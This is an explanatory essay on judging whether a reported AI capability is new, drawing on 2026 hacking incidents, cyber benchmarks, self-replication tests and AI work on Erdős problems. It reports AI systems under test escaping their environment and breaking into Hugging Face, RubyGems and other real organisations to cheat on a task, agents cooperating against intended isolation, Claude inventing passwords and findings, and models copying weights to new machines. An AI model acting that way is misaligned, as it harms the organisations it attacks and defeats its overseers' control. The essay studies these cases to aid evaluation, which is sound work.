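# Judging whether a reported AI capability is new or already within reach of current frontier models

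## What it means to call an AI capability new

AI developers regularly announce that one of their systems has done something striking, and researchers then disagree about whether the ability is new or one that existing systems were already known to have. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and intruded into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". One day later Alexander Barry, an analyst at a research group that measures AI progress, argued in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models' ability to do this was no surprise. In August Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators who examined the attack, wrote that it was far more severe than she had expected. Her account followed the investigators' 91-page report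 and renewed the argument over what the attack meant, according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines the frontier by capability, not by a fixed threshold of size or training compute, so the boundary moves as the technology improves and as models receive new tools and permissions. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work toward a goal in steps. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight.

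A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies tools, splits up the work and checks results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the tools and the code that combines them with the model. The same model can do more inside a better scaffold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about coding products such as Claude Code and Codex, which bring out more of what their models can do. So when a news story attributes a feat to "the model", the scaffold may be partly responsible.

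A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's models were attempting in July, has 898 tasks, each based on a real software flaw. Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while every other model listed solved fewer than 15. These scores are far enough apart to distinguish the models well. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that differences between models no longer show. The maximum achievable score can be well below 100 per cent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts it at about 65 per cent for ExploitGym, because its creators estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of the benchmark's flaws permit the attack that the task demands.

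In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. An exploit is a working method that uses a vulnerability to do something unauthorised. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are different skills. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview, judged the model a major advance in building exploits but thought its advance in finding vulnerabilities was unclear. Whether its hacking ability was new therefore had to be judged separately for each skill.

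### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, under stated conditions of tools, time and money, whereas a propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. For example, a locksmith has the capability to open the neighbours' front door but may have no propensity to do it.

Researchers can measure a model's propensity separately from its capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent an ordinary work assignment along with simulated tools that stand in for dangerous capabilities. Even a model too weak to do the dangerous thing by itself can choose to use the tool, so the test measures the model's choice regardless of its skill.

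The July statements conflict much less given this distinction, and OpenAI, Barry and Cotra could all be right. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" but described the capabilities only as "state-of-the-art", and it pointed to British government tests that had already found similar ones in simulation. Barry wrote about capability and treated the models' choice to attack a company in order to cheat on a test as a separate and very important matter. Cotra was surprised mostly by the agents' conduct: how many took part, how readily they cooperated although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and what they were trying to achieve.

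One can also ask whether a propensity is new. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had entered the systems of three real organisations using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. This was not a new capability in 2026, but the models' decision to attack real targets needed explaining. In its September assessment, Anthropic attributed it partly to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It judged the behaviour more severe than anything it had reported before, though not a new kind of misalignment. In a simulated re-creation of one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of trials, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic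 is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that propensity rises with capability.

### Four senses of "new"

The word "new" has at least four senses when applied to capability alone. Each compares the report with a different baseline, or idea of what came before. Suppose a system does X on a certain date.

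1. X is a *first known occurrence* if no earlier event on the public record fits the same description.
2. X is *beyond earlier models* if no earlier model could do X with the same tools, time and money.
3. X is *ahead of trend* if the system scores above the line that earlier models' scores would predict for that date.
4. X was *not forecast* if the people who had put predictions on record did not expect X by that date.

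A claim that an event is the first known of its kind rests on a search of the record, and the record keeps growing. In July, Platformer carefully described the Hugging Face attack, in *A big week for AI denialism*, as the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an attack. Within days, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April. It later found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. In September, Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey of Reuters described an 11 May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) asked how many more such incidents remain undiscovered.

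Whether the Hugging Face attack is still a first, given these cases, depends on how X is described. If X is "an AI agent under test gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems", the January incident came earlier. If X includes breaking out of an isolated environment through a zero-day, Anthropic's four cases do not count, because a configuration mistake had left their internet connection open. Almost any event is a first if the description is narrow enough, so it is best to settle the description before searching.

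Someone has to run earlier models to show that X is beyond them, because a search of the record may find no examples simply because nobody asked those models to do X. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did this with a simulated company network that had stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulated networks and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models in the title broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July intrusion, failed in every attempt. This is good evidence that the newer models can do something GPT-5.6 Sol can't under those conditions. It doesn't show how other developers' models would do, but AISI expects to test some of them.

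Capabilities beyond those of earlier models are common, because a new frontier model can usually do something that its predecessors could not. Judging whether a capability is also ahead of trend requires scores on a common scale for many models of different dates. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and drew a line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview, released to selected companies in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the line, meaning that it had the score the line reaches in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The uncertainty is considerable, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview.

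Whether anyone forecast X depends on what people wrote and when. Fortune (2026) recalled that safety researchers had warned for years of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and that others had often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander called the attack in some sense neither new nor surprising. He saw it as a natural result of two familiar facts, that AI systems had been cheating on benchmarks for years and that they had recently reached the level of top human hackers. These remarks show that people foresaw this kind of event, but not that anyone expected it by July 2026, and a warning without a date can never turn out false. Barry granted that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

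An invented example shows how a capability can be new in one sense but not in another. In June a software firm announces that its new model has repaired a bakery chain's corrupted payroll database, a job that would take a skilled person six hours. Nobody can find an earlier report of such a repair, so it is a first known occurrence. A tester then gives the same database, tools and budget to a model from the previous December, which also repairs it, so the job was not beyond earlier models. Nor is the repair ahead of trend. The best models could handle four-hour jobs of this type a year ago and eight-hour jobs in December, so the trend predicts sixteen-hour jobs by June. But database administrators surveyed in January had not forecast the repair, since they put the chance of an unaided one before the end of the year at 5 per cent. The firm is right to call the repair a first, and a critic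 would also be right to say that the capability is not new. Probably nobody had tried using a model to repair a corrupted payroll database before June.

Real announcements can also present an event as both new and expected. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that Hugging Face said the attack was different from anything it had handled before, but also that it matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

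### Why the baseline needs a date

Barry's argument holds for July 2026. He took as given what frontier models could do by then, and on that basis the intrusion was expected. But a graph in the same article shows Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as very large jumps above the earlier trend. An event can therefore be expected given July's models even though those models were a surprise in the spring. Someone who had stopped following the field in March and came back for the Hugging Face story would have met both surprises at once, and could reasonably have called the capability new.

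Whether a model is ahead of the trend also depends on when the trend was estimated. AISI estimates the length of security tasks a model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, at the first rate and 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9, at the second. A model that completed tasks five times as long as the best model could a year earlier would therefore be far ahead of the November trend but slightly behind the February one. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed even the February trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated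 break or the start of a faster trend.

The fair comparison for a reported capability is with the models that existed at the time of the event, which can be months before the news of it. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May, but the public didn't hear about it until September. The attack may look ordinary next to the models of September, but it should be compared with those of May. It also helps to name the model version. Some of those who found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that companies received in April was much stronger. Ho says these sceptics "weren't necessarily wrong".

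### Surprising to whom

Whether an event is surprising depends on what a person expected as well as on the event. The people who commented in 2026 started from very different information.

The public relied mostly on the news, which before July had reported no attack of this sort by an AI system acting by itself. Bueno Rebolledo and colleagues wrote in September that the run of revelations had "spooked the public". Security practitioners instead compare an event with the tools they use and the networks they know to be weak. When Mythos Preview alarmed governments in the spring, iTnews' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model likely 'overstated'* quoted Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, on a "really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". A researcher with early access to the model said that AI had been finding more bugs than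 people could deal with "for months if not years".

After the Hugging Face attack, the practitioner Thomas Ptacek said he believed that an open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download, could do this kind of thing in most networks if it had a suitable scaffold (quoted in Willison 2026). He thought the event was surprising only to people who had assumed that OpenAI's test environment was sounder. A test could settle his claim about earlier models, but he offered none. Barry's article is evidence against the claim, at least for attacks as hard as this one, because he held that open-weight models still lacked the relevant level of capability in July 2026. Anthropic's incidents lend Ptacek some support where defences are poor, because basic techniques were enough there, but the models that used them were newer than those he had in mind.

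People who run evaluations had seen the benchmark scores, so Barry could say the capability was to be expected. But their information also has gaps. Anthropic tests its models extensively before release and still did not anticipate its incidents, because it had never given a model an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds. Cotra also knew the field well, but a score on a hacking benchmark is little help in predicting what a thousand agents will do together.

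Employees of AI developers know about models and incidents that have not been made public. Booth, in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the attack felt like a big warning shot externally, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Such a model may look like a jump to an outsider who compares it with the best public model, but like one more step to an employee who knows the versions in between. A report that "experts were not surprised" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the experts were and what they had already seen.

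The best way to judge a particular report is to establish what the system did and how much help it had, and then to give the same task to earlier and cheaper models. The next step is to compare the result with the measured trend and account for effort and spending, since a large budget can produce results that look like those of a better model. Forecasts come last because one has to know what happened before checking whether people expected it.

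## Establishing what the system did, and with how much help

News of an impressive AI result usually gives only the outcome and the model's name, which is not enough to choose a baseline. If a software firm announces that its model repaired a payroll database, the model may have needed only a one-sentence prompt. Or two engineers may have located the damaged table, told the model which backup to compare it with, and discarded nine bad repairs before the tenth worked. In the second case, testing whether last year's model could have done the job requires giving it the same help from engineers and ten attempts.

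Six questions bring out most of the missing detail:

1. Who chose the goal, and who chose the targets?
2. Which steps did people take, including the checking of results?
3. Which safeguards were off?
4. How closely did the setting resemble the real thing?
5. How many attempts failed?
6. Could the system have remembered the answer or looked it up?

### Who decided and who did the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on companies and governments. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, and the company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention, and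 estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

The operators chose the targets and built the scaffold, which broke the campaign into small technical tasks and handed them to several instances of Claude. With little guidance, Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. At set points, the operators approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic's safeguards were on, but the operators had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

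Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results carefully. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several outside experts doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as it sounded. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many parts of the story plausible but probably overstated, and noted that state-backed groups have automated parts of their work for years. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen saw a hybrid, in which an AI system coordinated the steps while people supervised the critical decisions. She found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept and thought existing frameworks and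 scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, considered the attacks themselves trivial but thought people were wrong to dismiss them for that reason. He said the AI's role was new because it largely drove the orchestration, which meant deciding what to do next and putting the steps together.

Mitrokotsa's description of a hybrid fits Anthropic's own account, in which people approved every escalation. Her remark about scripts matters more for novelty, because if it is right, the orchestration was not new either. Giving experienced operators the same targets and only conventional automation would test this, but she cites no such trial. A fixed script would probably struggle with some of what Anthropic describes, such as reading an unfamiliar company's databases and judging which records are valuable. Some details also support Wilkes's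 position, since the operators relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools and their own programming went into connecting those tools to Claude. That leaves a narrower claim than the headline, which is that an AI system inside a scaffold built by skilled operators carried out most of the steps between human approvals, against real organisations, and occasionally succeeded.

### What a percentage of automation counts

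The 80 to 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. Anthropic describes it in one passage as a share of "tactical operations", but in another puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort", which ought to include choosing the targets and building the scaffold. Anthropic inferred the division from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. It could not see what the operators did elsewhere, so hours spent programming the scaffold or trying doubtful passwords by hand might not appear in its records.

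Anthropic also gives one stage of an intrusion as an example, listing Claude's actions in one column and the operators' in another. Claude's share of that stage depends heavily on the unit used to measure it.

| Unit counted | Claude | People | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% |
| Single actions | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Tasks, with the human review and approval as one task each | 5 | 2 | 71% |
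| Decisions to go ahead with the attack | 0 | 1 | 0% |

All four rows correctly describe the same few hours. Counting requests would give Claude an even higher share, since the campaign made several per second at its peak. But a conventional network scanner also sends thousands of probes after a person types one command, so by the same count it would do almost all the work. A high percentage can therefore reflect speed and repetition as much as independence.

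Asking what would have happened without the operators is more informative. Claude seems to have needed people to check for invented findings, because an operation that relies on passwords that don't work soon gets stuck. The approvals are harder to interpret. The operators may have kept those decisions because Claude made them badly, or because a spy agency prefers to choose its own targets. If the second explanation is right, Claude was capable of more autonomy than it had. We can't tell from this campaign, because the operators never let Claude continue alone. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, by contrast, no person chose the company as a target.

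### How hard the test was

In a controlled test, researchers can remove human help and see how far the system gets. They also choose how hard the task is, and a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing that difficulty.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested whether models could break into a computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Each agent received a single prompt with the goal and the name of the target. It had to find a flaw in a website, use it to take control of the machine, and copy over a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its scaffold. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 per cent.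 OpenAI's models went from 0 per cent with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. With 36 runs for each of the two Claude models, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 2 to 18 per cent and 65 to 90 per cent, so the rise for Claude is far too large to be luck.

Claude and GPT installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model. They could not copy themselves because Anthropic and OpenAI do not release these models' weights, so "self-replication" is not quite the right word for these results. The Qwen models that Palisade tested did copy their own weights. The best of them, the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 per cent of runs on a single data-centre graphics chip.

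Counts for the separate stages show that the rise from 6 to 81 per cent was not due to progress in hacking.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

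Opus 4 already broke in every time, so the task was saturated as a test of hacking from the start. Later models improved at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 mostly failed to move the very large files, about 119 gigabytes, while Opus 4.5 usually moved them but could rarely get the copied model to respond. These steps take system administration skills, which matter for self-replication, but the 81 per cent figure does not measure how fast models are learning to hack.

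Palisade made the break-ins easy, as Air and colleagues acknowledge. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally add, such as intrusion detection. Each also stored the password for the whole machine where the flaw would expose it, which real websites seldom do. The agents didn't have to search the internet for a vulnerable machine with suitable graphics chips, a search that Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the laboratory. In a harder demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from one prompt and spread through three further machines, on three continents in all, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine. This shows that such a chain is possible but is little evidence of how often it would succeed. In a related experiment, in which the agents also had to launch the next attack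 themselves, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

Results on similar-sounding tasks can differ widely. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which an older, weaker open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, copied itself in 70 per cent of runs when it already had access to the target machine. Opus 4 had full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. The tasks and scaffolds were different, so the two rates can't be used to compare the models' capabilities.

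Outside experts disagreed about what was new in the Palisade study. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said the mechanism was very familiar to anyone who had studied malware, and the agent's steps were fairly standard. He added that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because of the computing resources it would need. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described the system as "a worm with a planner attached", a worm being a program that spreads from computer to computer. He thought the new thing was the trajectory, from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. Watkins compares the steps with those of earlier malware, while Casanova-Mazet compares the models with earlier models. Both are right about their own comparison, but the trajectory measures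 installation more than intrusion.

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) criticises many earlier tests for giving models too much information, such as the name and version of the vulnerable program, or for presenting only one program to attack. Luo and colleagues built 300 target servers from 30 known flaws and surrounded each vulnerable program with one or three non-vulnerable ones. The agents received general-purpose security tools and the target's network address. Success rates for 19 models ranged from about 11 to 69 per cent, and increasing the number of non-vulnerable programs from one to three lowered them only modestly on average. So the lack of extra programs in earlier tests may matter less than Luo and colleagues feared. Their own servers still had no active defenders.

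### Safeguards, refusals and failed attempts

Developers often switch off a model's safeguards before testing what it can do. Anthropic did so with its public models for *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study of N-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has disclosed but some users have yet to patch. Switching off safeguards is the right way to measure capability, but it doesn't show what a customer could do with the released product, where the safeguards are on. The same study tested part of the Firefox browser by itself to make the results easier to verify. An attacker would still have to deal with the browser's other protections.

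Palisade's figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This is sensible for measuring capability, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36. Its success rate is therefore 33 per cent, as reported, but 15 per cent if refusals are counted. The lower figure measures how often the model completes the task when asked.

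How a study counts failed attempts can change its result just as much. Luo and colleagues ran each model three times against each server and counted the server as penetrated if any run succeeded. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would therefore score 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, on a best-of-three test. Which of the two rates matters depends on whether an attacker can try again without being noticed.

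Outside formal tests, failed attempts by AI systems often go unrecorded. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that people rarely publish negative results with AI, while positive ones go viral, The Decoder reported. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven therefore started a database of AI attempts at the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. In early 2026 it showed success rates of 1 to 2 per cent, with the successes clustered among the easier problems.

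### Whether the answer was already available

A system may repeat an existing answer that was in its training data, which researchers call contamination when the answer belongs to a test. It may also find the answer while working, through a web search or inside one of its tools. Using only flaws or problems newer than the training data guards against recall from training, but the system could still look up the answer.

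A 2024 dispute shows why both matter. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 15 real flaws that were already public. GPT-4, then among the best models, exploited 13 (87 per cent) when given the official description of each flaw, but only one (7 per cent) without the descriptions. The other nine models and two widely used security scanners exploited none. A flaw counted as exploited if at least one of five attempts succeeded, and GPT-4's success rate per attempt was 40 per cent. Fang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", one that appears in a stronger model but not at all in weaker ones.

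To limit how much GPT-4 could rely on memory, the test included 11 flaws, out of 15, that became public after its training data ended. GPT-4 exploited nine of those. But the agent could also search the web. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), security researcher Chris Rohlf reports finding existing exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the official database entry for each flaw linked to them. He concluded that GPT-4 had probably fetched and assembled other people's work. When he gave GPT-4 only one of the descriptions, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained.

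The fall from 87 to 7 per cent is consistent with both Rohlf's explanation and that of Fang and colleagues, who took it to mean that finding a flaw is much harder than exploiting it. A description tells the agent what to search for, so an agent that was copying public exploits would also succeed far less often without one. Fang and colleagues had some further evidence for their view. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in a third of cases, although it could then exploit only one.

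Rohlf showed only that the agent could have looked up the exploits. At least two of GPT-4's 13 successes must have involved flaws for which he found no public exploit. Records of the agent's searches would have settled most of the argument, but Fang and colleagues published neither those nor their code. They also withheld the prompt on ethical grounds, though they offered it on request. Rohlf proposed a better test, in which the model gets the description of the flaw but no internet access.

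Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test two years later. They gave models the patches for known flaws, which show what the maker changed, and cut off internet access. The 21 Windows flaws they used were from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended, so neither memory nor the web can explain the Windows results. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of these flaws and for eight of 18 in Firefox. Xiao and colleagues call it "not surprising" that current models can do this. Rohlf's doubt about whether models can exploit known flaws unaided no longer holds for the best models of 2026, regardless of how GPT-4 got its results in 2024.

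Even an offline test that uses recently disclosed security flaws can give a model access to a ready-made solution. Luo and colleagues gave their agents no web search, yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview exploited a flaw disclosed three months after its training data ended, because a standard security toolkit on the test machine contained an exploit for it. They correctly treat the flaw as previously unseen by the model, but choosing the right tool from a large collection, though a real skill, is different from writing an exploit.

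### The Erdős problems

Mathematics had a similar episode in October 2025. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and records which are open. Another mathematician, Mark Sellke, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. In Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025), Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. In remarks quoted by Slashdot, Bloom explained that "open" on his site only means that he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Weil deleted his post.

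GPT-5 had done something useful, because a forgotten solution can be hard to find in an old paper that uses different terminology. But the announcement described a different capability. Weil thought a word in a database meant that nobody had found a solution, when it meant only that one careful person didn't know of one.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes another mistaken claim, made at Christmas. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs in their early twenties, used GPT-5.2 to produce a proof for Problem 333 and posted it as apparently the first by an AI system working autonomously. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in 1977. In the October mistake GPT-5 had found papers, whereas here GPT-5.2 wrote a proof. If GPT-5.2 had not been exposed to the 1977 solution, it showed the same ability as if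 the problem had been open, and only the claim to be first was wrong. If it was reproducing something from its training data, the capability claim fails too. The existence of an old solution does not show which happened, but comparing the two arguments line by line would help.

Real solutions soon followed. On 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October, mainly by finding existing work, though at least two had an original proof by a model with little human input. In May a team at Google DeepMind reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems by itself, one of the few announcements to include the number of failures. The same month, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance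 conjecture, a well-known claim Erdős made in 1946 about points in the plane. Tim Gowers, a leading mathematician, said he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals without hesitation.

By the autumn, recall of published solutions was no longer a serious explanation for the main results. AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines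 of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. An earlier published proof of such a famous conjecture could hardly have gone unnoticed.

The model may still have relied on a milder kind of recall, combining known ideas that nobody had put together. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating described OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in this way, saying it used many things that people had "toyed with". His first impression of the full proof was different. But even a proof assembled entirely from familiar ideas is new, and human mathematicians work this way much of the time. It also remains unclear how much help Claude had. A checking program can confirm that the Riemann proof is correct, but not how Alpöge and Claude divided the work.

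### Undiscovered flaws and sealed evidence

Security researchers can guard against recall by having a model look for flaws that nobody has reported, known as zero-days. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came to rely mainly on zero-days for this reason in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known flaws in the Linux operating system, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. No walkthrough exists for an undiscovered flaw, so a model that finds such a flaw must have worked it out from the software.

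This argument has a small gap. Someone may have described the flaw on an obscure mailing list without the maker knowing, just as there were solutions to Erdős problems that Bloom didn't know of. The risk is smaller than in mathematics, because a serious flaw in widely used software tends to get fixed once it is described publicly, whereas a paper can stay forgotten for decades. A model may also find a flaw by looking for a pattern it learned from a similar flaw in another program. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques in Mythos Preview's exploits are well understood, and add that most human experts reuse known kinds of flaw too.

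A reported zero-day must also be real, and Claude's fabrications in the espionage campaign show that it may not be. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how a program handles memory, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 reports of such errors from Opus 4.6, and all of them were genuine.

Outsiders, however, could check very little of this in April 2026. More than 99 per cent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, in this case 224 binary digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct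 the file from the string, so publishing the string gives nothing away unless the file is short or predictable enough to guess. Nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same string either, so the laboratory cannot swap in another document later.

The laboratory writes up a flaw, computes the hash of the document, and publishes the hash on a known date. It reports the flaw privately to the software's maker. After the fix, it releases the document, and anyone can compute its hash again. If it matches the published one, the laboratory had exactly that document on the earlier date. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw. For flaws reported by 7 April, the day of the announcement, the latest deadline was 20 August 2026.

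The hash proves almost nothing about the finding until the document is released. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files "could be empty". A laboratory could also publish many hashes and later release only the documents that turned out well. Anthropic guarded against this by committing to release every document on its list, so that a missing one would be noticeable. Even a matching document establishes only what the laboratory had written down and when. Readers still have to trust the laboratory's account of how much people helped and how many searches found nothing, and they cannot tell whether an older model would have found the same flaw in the same code.

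## Testing whether earlier and cheaper models can do the same

The most direct way to test whether a capability is new is to give an older model the same task under the same conditions. Testers also try small, cheap models from the same period. If one of these succeeds, the task did not require a frontier model.

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, several security companies and researchers tested whether earlier and cheaper models could do the same things. Some concluded that small models could do much of what Mythos Preview had done, while others concluded that even the leading public models could not. Much of the disagreement arose because they had given the models different tasks.

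### Anthropic's comparison with its previous model

On 7 April Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Their examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security; a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an outsider take full control of certain servers; and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw and built a working exploit for it without human help after the first request.

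Two tests compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In one, both models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. hugobowne's *Firefox 147*, a digest of Anthropic's system card, gives the number of trials as 250, five for each of 50 kinds of crash, so the success rates were 0.8 and 72.4 per cent.

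A difference that large can't be luck, but it may depend heavily on a few easy flaws. With the two easiest removed, Mythos Preview still had an overall success rate of 85.2 per cent. That figure, like its 84.0 per cent on the full set, seems to include partial successes, so it doesn't show how many complete exploits remained. As in Anthropic's N-day study, neither model had to get past the browser's other protections. The comparison is still fair, but the 72.4 per cent doesn't measure how often Mythos Preview could take over a real user's machine.

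The other test used about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. Each model had one run at each entry point, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

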